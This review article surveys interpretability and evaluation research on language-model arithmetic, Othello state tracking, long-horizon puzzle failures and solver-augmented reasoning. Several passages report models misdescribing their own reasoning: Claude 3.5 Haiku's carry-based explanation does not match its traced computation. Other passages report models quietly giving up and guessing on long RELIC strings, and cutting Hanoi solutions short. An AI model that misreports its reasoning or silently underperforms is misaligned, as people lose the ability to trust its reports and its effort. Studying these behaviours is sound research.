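| Rule | Answers it favours | 75 | 80 | 84 | 85 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number in the forties plus one in the thirties | 70 to 88 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two numbers of about this size | 80 to 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
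| Odd plus even | Odd numbers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainders of 2 and 3 after division by 5 | Multiples of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Total* | | *3* | *3* | *2* | *4* | *3* |

Each rule allows at least 19 answers, but only 85 satisfies all four. No rule adds the numbers column by column, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

If we delete the odd-plus-even rule, 80 and 85 tie. If we keep it but add a faulty rule that favours 70 to 79, then 75 ties with 85. A model that works this way can therefore fail even when many rules apply. Nikankin and colleagues similarly found that the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

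The researchers also removed all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, on problems where that type of rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model could still solve many of the affected problems because several other types of rule also applied to them.

In a second test, they removed neurons whose rules matched a particular problem. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both in the finished model and at earlier points in its training. The model therefore relies heavily on these rules, which don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

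"Heuristic" here includes rules that are incomplete but never wrong, as well as cues that can suggest a wrong answer. For example, an odd number plus an even number is always odd, but this rule alone doesn't determine the sum. The parity shortcut for permutations is also incomplete but never wrong. A bag of rules could be exact over a limited range if it had enough of them. For example, the last two digits of a sum and an estimate that is off by less than 50 together determine the whole sum. But a rule about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with seven-digit numbers, whereas column addition works at any length.

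### Do symbols, words and code use the same neurons?

If these neurons respond to the numbers themselves, they should also work when the same sum appears in a story or a program. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (July 2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. They wrote the same calculations as bare symbols, Python code and word problems, and ranked the important neurons separately for each format.

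The three lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later feed-forward layers preserved nearly all of Llama 3 8B's performance on addition and subtraction, as long as the shared set was large enough. Performance dropped quickly when the shared neurons were removed, while removing random neurons had little effect.

For calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, Naganna and colleagues then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

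The copied activations come from layers where the answer is already forming, so they may just transfer the answer itself. The test shows that the formats share a final stage, but not why that stage went wrong in the failed run. An earlier part of the model may have misread the story or passed on the wrong numbers.

The neurons in the shared set did not always keep the same roles across formats. In Llama 3 8B, only 30.6 percent kept exactly the same set of labels in all three formats, although this was far above chance. For addition alone, the figure was 53.9 percent.

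Sharing neurons did not make the models indifferent to wording, either. These are the percentages of 2,520 multiplications that each model got right:

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4 | 96.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0 | 90.3 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0 | 73.3 | 48.2 |

The smallest model was more than three times as accurate with code as with symbols. The three formats share much of the arithmetic mechanism, but how well the model uses it still depends on the surface form. None of the formats gave a symbol a new meaning, so the study can't show whether telling a model that + means subtract would activate its subtraction neurons.

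### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. Their method breaks the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable properties of the text, and estimates how these features affect each other.

Researchers found two main paths running in parallel when a language model adds 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the answer is correct even though the estimate is off by three.

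The same last-digit feature was active in texts with no written sum. In one academic citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its founding ended in 9, so the publication year had to end in 5. The model predicted 1995. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature helps with addition in general, not only in text that looks like arithmetic.

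When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Their tracing had instead found the two parallel paths. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, but learned to do it by a separate process. The mismatch affects how far people can trust a model's account of its reasoning.

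The school method that Haiku described involves a small piece of state tracking. The carry is the state, and each column updates it:

next carry = 1 if x + y + carry ≥ 10, otherwise 0

Here x and y are the digits in the column. For 36 + 59, the rough estimate settles the tens digit, so Haiku doesn't need a separate carry. For longer sums, a model may use something like a carry, but an unreliable one. *Close enough?* (2026) describes research in which errors in long sums, such as those with ten digits, tended to be off by one because noise pushed an internal carry signal across a digit boundary.

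### Adding by turning a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more unified method. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number partly as its position on several dials. On a dial with T marks, the number a has the position:

(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

The main cycles used to represent a number have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together with a straight line for the number's overall size, they form a shape that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

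Adding two numbers then means adding their rotations. On the ten-mark dial, 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths, which add up to one and a half turns and end at 5, the last digit of the sum. On the hundred-mark dial, the two rotations add up to 95 hundredths of a turn. That dial could in principle give the whole answer, but its marks are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the ten-mark dial, so a little noise would turn 95 into 94 or 96.

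To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activations for the first number with a fitted version built from only nine components. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. The model therefore uses most of what the helix captures. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines two rotations into one, and their evidence was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B.

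Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of that model that fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with a period of 10 fires for every tenth sum, so on its own it looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' remainder rules. But the neurons in a group add up to an arrow that points to the correct mark on a dial. The rules and the rotation may therefore describe the same computation at different levels, single neurons and whole groups.

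Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while removing all the other neurons in that layer's feed-forward part lowered it only to 86 percent. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons for odd and even, the model shifted some probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, much as deleting a rule would in the invented example.

The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activations from such questions into ordinary sums, which often made the model answer with the total from the original question. Even when the model had answered a month question incorrectly, the copied activations produced the correct total 63 percent of the time. In those cases, the model had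 added correctly but made a mistake when converting the total to a month.

Other models may add in other ways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained from scratch on addition, how numbers are split into tokens affects whether dials appear. When each sum fits in one token, several methods work, and the result can depend on the training algorithm.

### A board built from local rules

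The board game Othello can show how many small rules would keep track of something that changes, which arithmetic can't do because a sum has one answer and no history. A player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, and a square can change owner repeatedly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on the configuration of the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

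Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, that predicts legal Othello moves more than 99 percent of the time. They showed, by editing its record of the board, that it uses this record to make its predictions.

Early linear probes of Othello-GPT's internal record of the board, trained to classify squares as black, white or empty, were wrong more than 20 percent of the time, while more complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7 percent. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* showed that linear probes are enough, because the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With those labels, linear probes were more than 99 percent accurate from the fourth layer onwards.

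In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found similar board features in all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual network.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues that the model works out the board by combining many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. If a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't check who owned B4 and C4, so it sometimes marks them wrongly, and later layers have to correct the mistake. Probes showed the model's estimates for many squares rising and falling from layer to layer, as we would expect if it were adding together rules that are usually right.

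Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played. Corners are rarely legal early in a game, so the move number helps predict legal moves without any information about the discs. The model has this surface heuristic as well as a representation of the board.

Lin and colleagues worked out only a few rules in detail and couldn't exclude the possibility that the model also uses a more compact method. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched more widely in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* and found that short sets of if-then conditions describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. But those neurons mostly use the board state to find legal moves, so this result reveals little about how earlier layers computed that state.

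Singh and colleagues also removed the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent when a different pattern made the move legal. The rules matter, but in most cases other parts of the model kept the probability above that threshold.

### When is a bag of rules an algorithm?

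A reader of Lin and colleagues' post objected that many local checks can still amount to an algorithm. An ordinary Othello program also checks one square after another. If a computer ran all those checks at once, a researcher looking at the hardware would see many small, seemingly unrelated rules. On this view, the question is whether a short description, such as "apply the same flipping rule to every line in every direction", could generate all of them.

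Another reader pointed out that a transformer's architecture leaves few alternatives. Results can't pass back down to its lower layers, so it can't use one fully computed board to work out the next. Eight layers are also too few to replay up to 60 moves one at a time. Rules that are probably right, followed by corrections, may be close to the best such a network can do.

These objections show why local rules alone aren't conclusive, but they don't show that Othello-GPT's rules are complete. Lin and colleagues note that the model, even with millions of parameters, still makes about one illegal prediction in 10,000, while a simple program makes none. Gaps in the model's rules for rare positions could explain these errors, though Lin and colleagues didn't test this.

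Othello-GPT can both exploit superficial statistics and maintain a representation of the board, although *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents these as alternatives. The model's moves depend on its internal representation of the board, but it may compute that representation with rules that sometimes fail. Patching the representation can establish that the moves depend on it, but not how the model computes it.

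The difference should be visible in the model's mistakes. If its rules produce a wrong board and it uses that board correctly, its illegal move should be legal on the board the probe reads. If the board is right but the model misuses it, the move should be illegal on both the actual board and the one the probe reads. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B could compute the right total and still name the wrong month.

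## Do failures on longer problems show that no state is kept?

Othello-GPT makes about one illegal prediction in 10,000. At that rate, it would finish a 60-move game without a mistake more than 99 percent of the time, but would make about 100 mistakes in a million moves. Any solver that errs occasionally will fail if the problem is long enough, so falling accuracy on longer problems doesn't by itself show that a model relies on surface heuristics.

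Suppose a model tracks the state and applies each change correctly with probability p. If its errors are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ:

| Correct at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

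H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is right 99 percent of the time at each step can complete about 69 steps with a success rate of one half, and one that is right 99.9 percent of the time can complete about 693. A test of single steps would hardly detect the difference.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the model never corrects itself. If errors cluster in a few hard problems, more problems will come out right than the formula predicts. If each error leads to others, fewer will come out right. In some tasks, later steps also erase errors. For example, a model with the wrong value for x has the right one again once the program sets x to 4.

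Scoring matters too, because a test that asks only for the final answer gives credit when two errors cancel. In the two-box problem, a model that misses each swap with probability e is right whenever it has missed an even number of them:

P(right) = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

If e is 1 percent, the model is right 57 percent of the time after 100 swaps and 50 percent after 500. Even a model that tracks the boxes almost perfectly will eventually score at chance, so a score near chance on long problems doesn't prove that the model was guessing.

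### How can we tell a slip from a heuristic?

The written steps give more information than the score. Suppose a model tracking three boxes writes the wrong arrangement after the seventh swap. If the model then applies the eighth swap correctly to that wrong arrangement, it is still following the rules. To detect this, a researcher has to score each line against the model's own previous line instead of the true state.

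The position of the first mistake also helps distinguish a model that tracks state but sometimes slips from one that only counts swaps. If the model slips at a constant rate, its first mistake should come at about the same point in a long problem as in a very long one. A model that only counts swaps can go wrong as early as the second swap, and its wrong answers will vary with the number of swaps.

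### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on long sequences of steps, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the result. The models had to answer without writing out steps.

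All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5 percent per turn to produce that many failures, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect start. Sinha and colleagues also scored each update against the model's own previous total, and accuracy by that measure fell as the runs went on.

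To find out why, they edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes the models made. Errors in this task are therefore not independent, and pⁿ is too high an estimate for a model whose context includes its own mistakes. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their chains of thought didn't refer back to those answers.

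In another test, the models received all the words at once and had to give a single total. Without a chain of thought, none of the models could add more than about six numbers reliably. The reasoning models went much further. These are the longest lists that four of them could add with at least 80 percent accuracy:

| Model | Numbers added |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
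| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the formula, GPT-5 made an error about once in 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about once in 540. Both got more than 99.8 percent of steps right, but GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long.

But a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a model can group the numbers in any way and need not record a total after each one. The PDDL tests provide better evidence of state tracking, because newer models wrote valid plans of several hundred steps, in which each action had to be legal after all the actions before it.

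### Up to ten swaps

The order of the changes matters in all three tasks in Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*. In the first, three people standing in a line change places; in the second, three people exchange what they are holding; and in the third, switches turn the lights in three rooms on or off. The researchers generated 50 sequences of ten changes for each task and asked models about the state after every change.

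The table shows the percentage of correct answers about what a person is holding. The last row is for a program that answers from the starting arrangement and ignores the swaps.

| Number of swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 100 | 84 | 47 | 39 | 35 | 36 |
| Llama 3 70B, no chain of thought requested | 100 | 100 | 58 | 38 | 32 | 24 |
| Llama 3 70B, chain of thought | 100 | 100 | 72 | 86 | 82 | 62 |
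| GPT-4o, no chain of thought requested | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Program that ignores the swaps | 100 | 35 | 40 | 37 | 40 | 34 |

A constant error rate per swap doesn't explain GPT-3.5's scores well. A model that handles one swap correctly 84 percent of the time should handle two correctly at least 71 percent of the time, but GPT-3.5 scored 47 percent. With only 50 sequences, chance could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

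After three swaps, GPT-3.5 was right about a third of the time. Guessing at random among the three answers or ignoring the swaps would give the same score. To separate these two explanations, Rezaee and colleagues ran a version of the line task with only questions whose answers had changed since the start. The models that could follow a few changes but not many lost the most accuracy on these questions. This suggests that when they lost track of the changes, they partly relied on the starting arrangement, which is a surface heuristic.

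GPT-4o was almost perfect even when the prompt didn't ask for a chain of thought. But its answers grew longer as the number of changes rose (correlation 0.85), so it was probably writing out steps anyway.

The lights task shows that accuracy depends heavily on whether a later change can erase an earlier mistake. Pressing a switch sets a light on or off whatever its previous state, so only the last press that affects a room matters. Without being asked for a chain of thought, Llama 3 70B was right 88 percent of the time after five presses, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. After five exchanges of objects, it did no better than guessing.

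### Does the grammar generate this string?

Models can also change their method when a problem gets longer. The best evidence comes from Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, a test in which a model has to decide whether a grammar can produce a given string of symbols. A grammar here is a list of replacement rules. For example:

- S becomes A B
- A becomes C D, and B becomes E F
- C becomes t43, D becomes t51, E becomes t66, and F becomes t72

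Starting from S, these rules produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". Petty and colleagues generated 200 random grammars, each with up to 500 rules that replace one symbol with two others, and strings of up to 50 symbols. For the strings that a grammar couldn't produce, they used random sequences, which should be easier to reject than near misses.

They tested eight models from early 2025. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 70 percent, followed by GPT-4.1-mini at 63 percent and o4-mini at 59 percent. The three small open models scored 48 or 49 percent. Every model fell to about chance on the largest grammars, and accuracy dropped quickly once strings were longer than about 5 to 15 symbols.

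Some of the wrong answers varied with string length. GPT-4.1-mini and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano answered "yes" to nearly all the 50-symbol strings, while GPT-4.1 answered "no" to most strings of any length. A "no" could come from a search that failed to find the right rules. But no derivation exists for a random string, so occasional slips are a poor explanation for a model that answers "yes" to almost every long string.

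The models' chains of thought support the same conclusion. Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify chains of thought from the three GPT-4.1 models by whether they worked through the rules or relied on a heuristic, such as assuming that a long string is probably valid. GPT-5 agreed with human readers on 83 percent of a sample of 62. The models mostly followed the rules on very short strings, but the share of chains that did so fell quickly as the strings got longer. In one case, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 correctly rejected a string, but its reason was that the string lacked "t27", a symbol that was not in the grammar.

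OpenAI doesn't publish the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but it reports how many tokens they use. Their token counts rose with string length at first and then fell, as they did for the GPT-4.1 models. Petty and colleagues infer that o3 and o4-mini also began to guess, and call this "quiet quitting". The inference is plausible, given how far the two models' accuracy fell, but token counts alone can't show what the models were writing.

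Some failure was inevitable on longer strings. A standard method for this problem tries every way of splitting every stretch of the string in two. A string of five symbols has 20 such splits and a string of 50 has 20,825. The solver may have to compare each split with up to 500 rules, which makes more than 10 million comparisons for the longer string, far too many to write out. The models' token use is more revealing. They could apply the rules to short strings, but they stopped trying on longer ones, and their token use peaked at only about a tenth of their limits.

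This task also requires search, because the solver has to work out which rules to apply, whereas the box problem gives every change in order. Failure on long strings is therefore weaker evidence about state tracking than failure on a long list of swaps would be.

### Failing when there is nothing to remember

A model can fail at planning even when the prompt states exactly what is currently true. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) splits planning into eight skills and has 130 questions for each, drawn from 13 domains. One skill is listing everything a given action would make true or false, and another is listing every action possible in the current state. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

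| Model | Effects of one action | All possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77 | 5 |

Losing track over many steps can't explain the low scores on questions about which actions are possible, because each question involves only one state. If a longer planning test required both tracking the state and identifying possible actions, a model that couldn't tell which actions were possible might look like one that had lost the state.

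Kokel and colleagues conclude that the models lack even the most basic ability to identify possible actions, but in their test, as with the full program traces, one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. This strict scoring explains only part of the failure, since giving partial credit for incomplete lists with no invented actions would raise o1-preview's score only to 57 percent.

The researchers also limited most models to 1,000 tokens of output, which is very little for a reasoning model and may largely explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored only 5 percent. The prompts described the rules in ordinary prose. When Kokel and colleagues added the formal PDDL rules, DeepSeek-V3's score for listing possible actions rose from 21 to 32 percent, so part of the model's difficulty came from the wording.

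Another question asked for the position of the first impossible action in a plan. o1-preview gave the exact position only 26 percent of the time, but 86 percent of its wrong answers were off by one. It was within one place of the right answer about 90 percent of the time. A model that had lost the state early in the plan would be unlikely to come this close, so many of these errors may be miscounts.

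### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known argument over longer problems began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved rearranging blocks, swapping two rows of checkers, and taking actors and their agents across a river in a small boat.

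The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning doesn't generalise beyond a certain level of complexity.

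Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the tests were at fault. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the scoring counted these cases as failures. The largest Hanoi solutions wouldn't fit within the output limit, since each move takes about ten tokens and 13 disks require 8,191 moves. Some models stopped early, with remarks such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one. He calls this test preliminary because he could afford only a few trials.

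Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper. They removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their main conclusion. The models were already failing at seven or eight disks, and the 255-move solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, which is too early for an output limit to explain.

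A constant error rate doesn't explain it either. If half of all attempts fail by move 40, that rate would be about 1.7 percent per move, and the model would complete a 31-move solution only 58 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31-move puzzle. It also got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The chance of an error at each move must therefore depend on the puzzle's size.

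The models may still have kept state. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles, they went straight to the list of moves without writing where the disks were after each one. Any record of the disks' positions had to be in their activations, so the collapse is weak evidence about what a model can do when it writes the state down.

Success on this puzzle would be hard to interpret too. If we number the disks from the smallest, the shortest solution moves them in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Which disk moves depends only on how many times the move number can be divided by 2, and a similar pattern gives the peg. A solver can therefore list every move correctly by counting moves, without tracking the disks.

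The programs that the models wrote for Lawsen show that they knew the algorithm, which is a standard example in programming courses. Writing an algorithm is a different task from carrying it out, and the models also failed when Shojaee and colleagues gave them the algorithm. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe these as failures of execution, not of reasoning. But state tracking means executing a known rule step by step, so the failures are still evidence against state tracking.

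### Short stages and solvable puzzles

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Neither the output limit nor a state lost over a long answer can fully explain this, because the answers were short and every request began with the right position. But errors could still add up across requests, since one wrong move spoiled the whole attempt. The model had only ten attempts at each number of disks.

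They also had two copies of the model take turns, which worked less well and caused trouble with as few as four disks. In most of these attempts, the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing. The copies seem to have tracked the disks well enough to obey the rules, but not to have worked out how to make progress. A score based only on solved puzzles would not distinguish this from losing track of the disks.

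Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got a different result on the river puzzle when they used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which requires about 200 crossings. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

Gemini did worse on the short version with three seats than on the long one with four, so the number of steps clearly wasn't what made this puzzle hard. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly. No pair ever separates, so no crossing can break the rules, and the solver only has to know how many pairs are left. With three seats, some pairs have to split up, so the solver has to keep track of individual people and check who is on each bank before every crossing.

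## How far can a model's reasoning on formal tasks be trusted?

Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve a river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but it struggled with five pairs and a three-person boat. Checking the 200 crossings in its solution to the larger puzzle would justify accepting that solution, but not expecting the same success on the smaller one.

A user may want to trust a model's answer, its written reasoning as a true account of how it reached that answer, or its ability to solve an unfamiliar problem. The table shows what the model's use of a surface heuristic or a tracked state would imply for each.

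| What the user trusts | If the model used a surface heuristic | If the model tracked the state |
|---|---|---|
| This answer | Right as long as the cue matches the state, which the answer alone can't show | Right unless the model slipped, which is more likely over many steps |
| The written reasoning | May describe rules that the model didn't use | A true account if the model kept the state in the text, but possibly a false one if it kept the state in its activations |
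| Success on the next problem | Depends on whether the cue still works | Should carry over to new names and orders, with more slips on longer problems |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of its own addition shows that a correct answer can come with a false description of how the model reached it. But trusting a single answer doesn't have to require knowing the mechanism, because other software can often check the answer.

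### Which answers can a program certify?

A plan validator such as VAL, which scored the PDDL tests, applies the transition rule f to each action in turn. Starting from the initial state, it checks that the action is legal and computes the next state, then checks the goal at the end of the plan. A plan that passes will work, regardless of how it was produced. Checking a 1,000-step plan takes 1,000 such steps, although finding the plan may take a very large search.

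But a validator needs a plan to check. For example, o1-preview wrongly called 11.5 percent of the solvable random-string puzzles impossible, and in those cases it gave no plan to validate. Confirming that no plan exists takes a complete search or a proof. A validator also doesn't check requirements missing from the goal, so it would accept a delivery plan that needlessly drives round the city twice.

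Running a program shows what it prints, but if a model wrote the program, passing a set of tests shows only that it is correct on those cases. For example, a program that names the other object whenever the text mentions a swap would pass every one-swap test but give the wrong answer when the same two objects are swapped twice.

A proof checker can cover every case at once. In Lean, an author states a theorem formally and supplies a proof, and the software checks that each step follows from the accepted rules. It can't check that the formal statement means what the author intended. Suppose someone proves that a program for the box problem always leaves exactly one object in each box. Even if the proof is correct, the program could still put the coin in the wrong box, because the theorem doesn't specify which object goes where.

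The rules can also be wrong. In the game *farmers*, the Gemini 2.5 models applied a sensible restriction that the written rules omit. A checker built from those rules would mark the models' answers wrong, even if the game's designer had forgotten to include the restriction.

### How much does a solver help?

A model can also translate a problem into formal logic and leave the reasoning to a solver, a program that draws logical conclusions. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, compared this method with having the model write out its reasoning steps and answer unaided. Each method had one attempt per problem. If the solver couldn't read the translation, the system guessed at random.

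The evaluation used three standard sets of logic problems. In ProofWriter, the model is given facts and rules and must decide whether a statement is true, false or undetermined. PrOntoQA has similar questions about fictional characters, and LogicalDeduction consists of puzzles about arranging things in order.

| Model | ProofWriter, unaided | ProofWriter, with solver | Average change over the three sets |
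|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% | 98.7% | +0.63 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.9% | 98.6% | +0.36 points |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 98.7% | −0.13 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% | 98.7% | −0.25 points |

All four models scored 100 percent on PrOntoQA with either method and at least 98.7 percent on LogicalDeduction, so a solver could improve their scores very little. Earlier systems had gained much more. One raised GPT-4's scores on ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction by about 12 points each, and another raised GPT-4o's score on ProofWriter by 18.7 points. Those systems could also revise their translations or vote among several, so better models may not explain the whole difference.

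Wang and colleagues then generated harder problems that needed up to 17 steps of inference. The solver method and unaided reasoning both stayed above 90 percent accuracy on problems of up to five steps. The solver method led by 5 percentage points on problems of six to nine steps, and its lead grew to 14 points on problems of 14 to 17 steps. On the longest problems, it kept 76.7 percent of the accuracy it had on the shortest ones, compared with 62.2 percent for unaided reasoning.

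Extra facts about other people or things had no clear effect on accuracy, with or without the solver. Extra facts and rules that led to irrelevant conclusions lowered the model's unaided accuracy from 83 to 77 percent and its accuracy with the solver from 86.7 to 83.7 percent.

The drop in unaided accuracy on longer problems isn't evidence of a surface heuristic, because a model that made mistakes on about 3 percent of steps would lose roughly as much. Most of the errors Wang and colleagues examined were wrong inferences or misread premises, and few involved invented facts.

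With the solver, the mistakes came from translating the text into formulas. Longer problems gave the model more chances to define the same property twice or apply a rule to the wrong thing. The solver then made valid deductions from the wrong formulas. Wang and colleagues note that even a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the formulas mean the same as the original text.

The solver's advantage may be larger than these results suggest. The researchers tried to remove badly worded problems by discarding any where a language model's direct answer differed from the solver's. This filter would also remove well-worded problems that models tend to get wrong without the solver.

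Translating a problem into formulas is a separate skill from solving it. With a solver, open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters performed nearly as well as GPT-5, but models of 1 to 4 billion often wrote formulas that the solver couldn't parse. Two small DeepSeek models did not follow the instruction to translate and tried to solve the problems in prose.

### Can a system of heuristics produce new mathematics?

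Language models produced new mathematics in 2026, which makes it hard to believe that they only exploit surface cues. One of the clearest cases concerns two old computer science problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had barely improved on either method. Researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponents and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too.

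*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. If we ignore constant factors, the lower 3SUM exponent saves only about 1 percent of the steps for a million numbers. The result matters because so much other work relied on the exponents being exactly 2 and 3.

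Claude discovered the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. Instead, the model developed a fast algorithm, first for typical inputs and then for all of them. It produced 16 million output tokens in the session, with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result, and an Anthropic model verified the main theorems in Lean.

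The central step computes a few chosen entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. It adapts an existing method for multiplying such matrices by leaving out every operation that affects only the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other multiplication methods, without success.

This result rules out the strongest version of the heuristic view, that models can only give the answer usually associated with a question. The usual answer here was that nobody could beat the exponents. The model reached the opposite conclusion without a published proof to copy.

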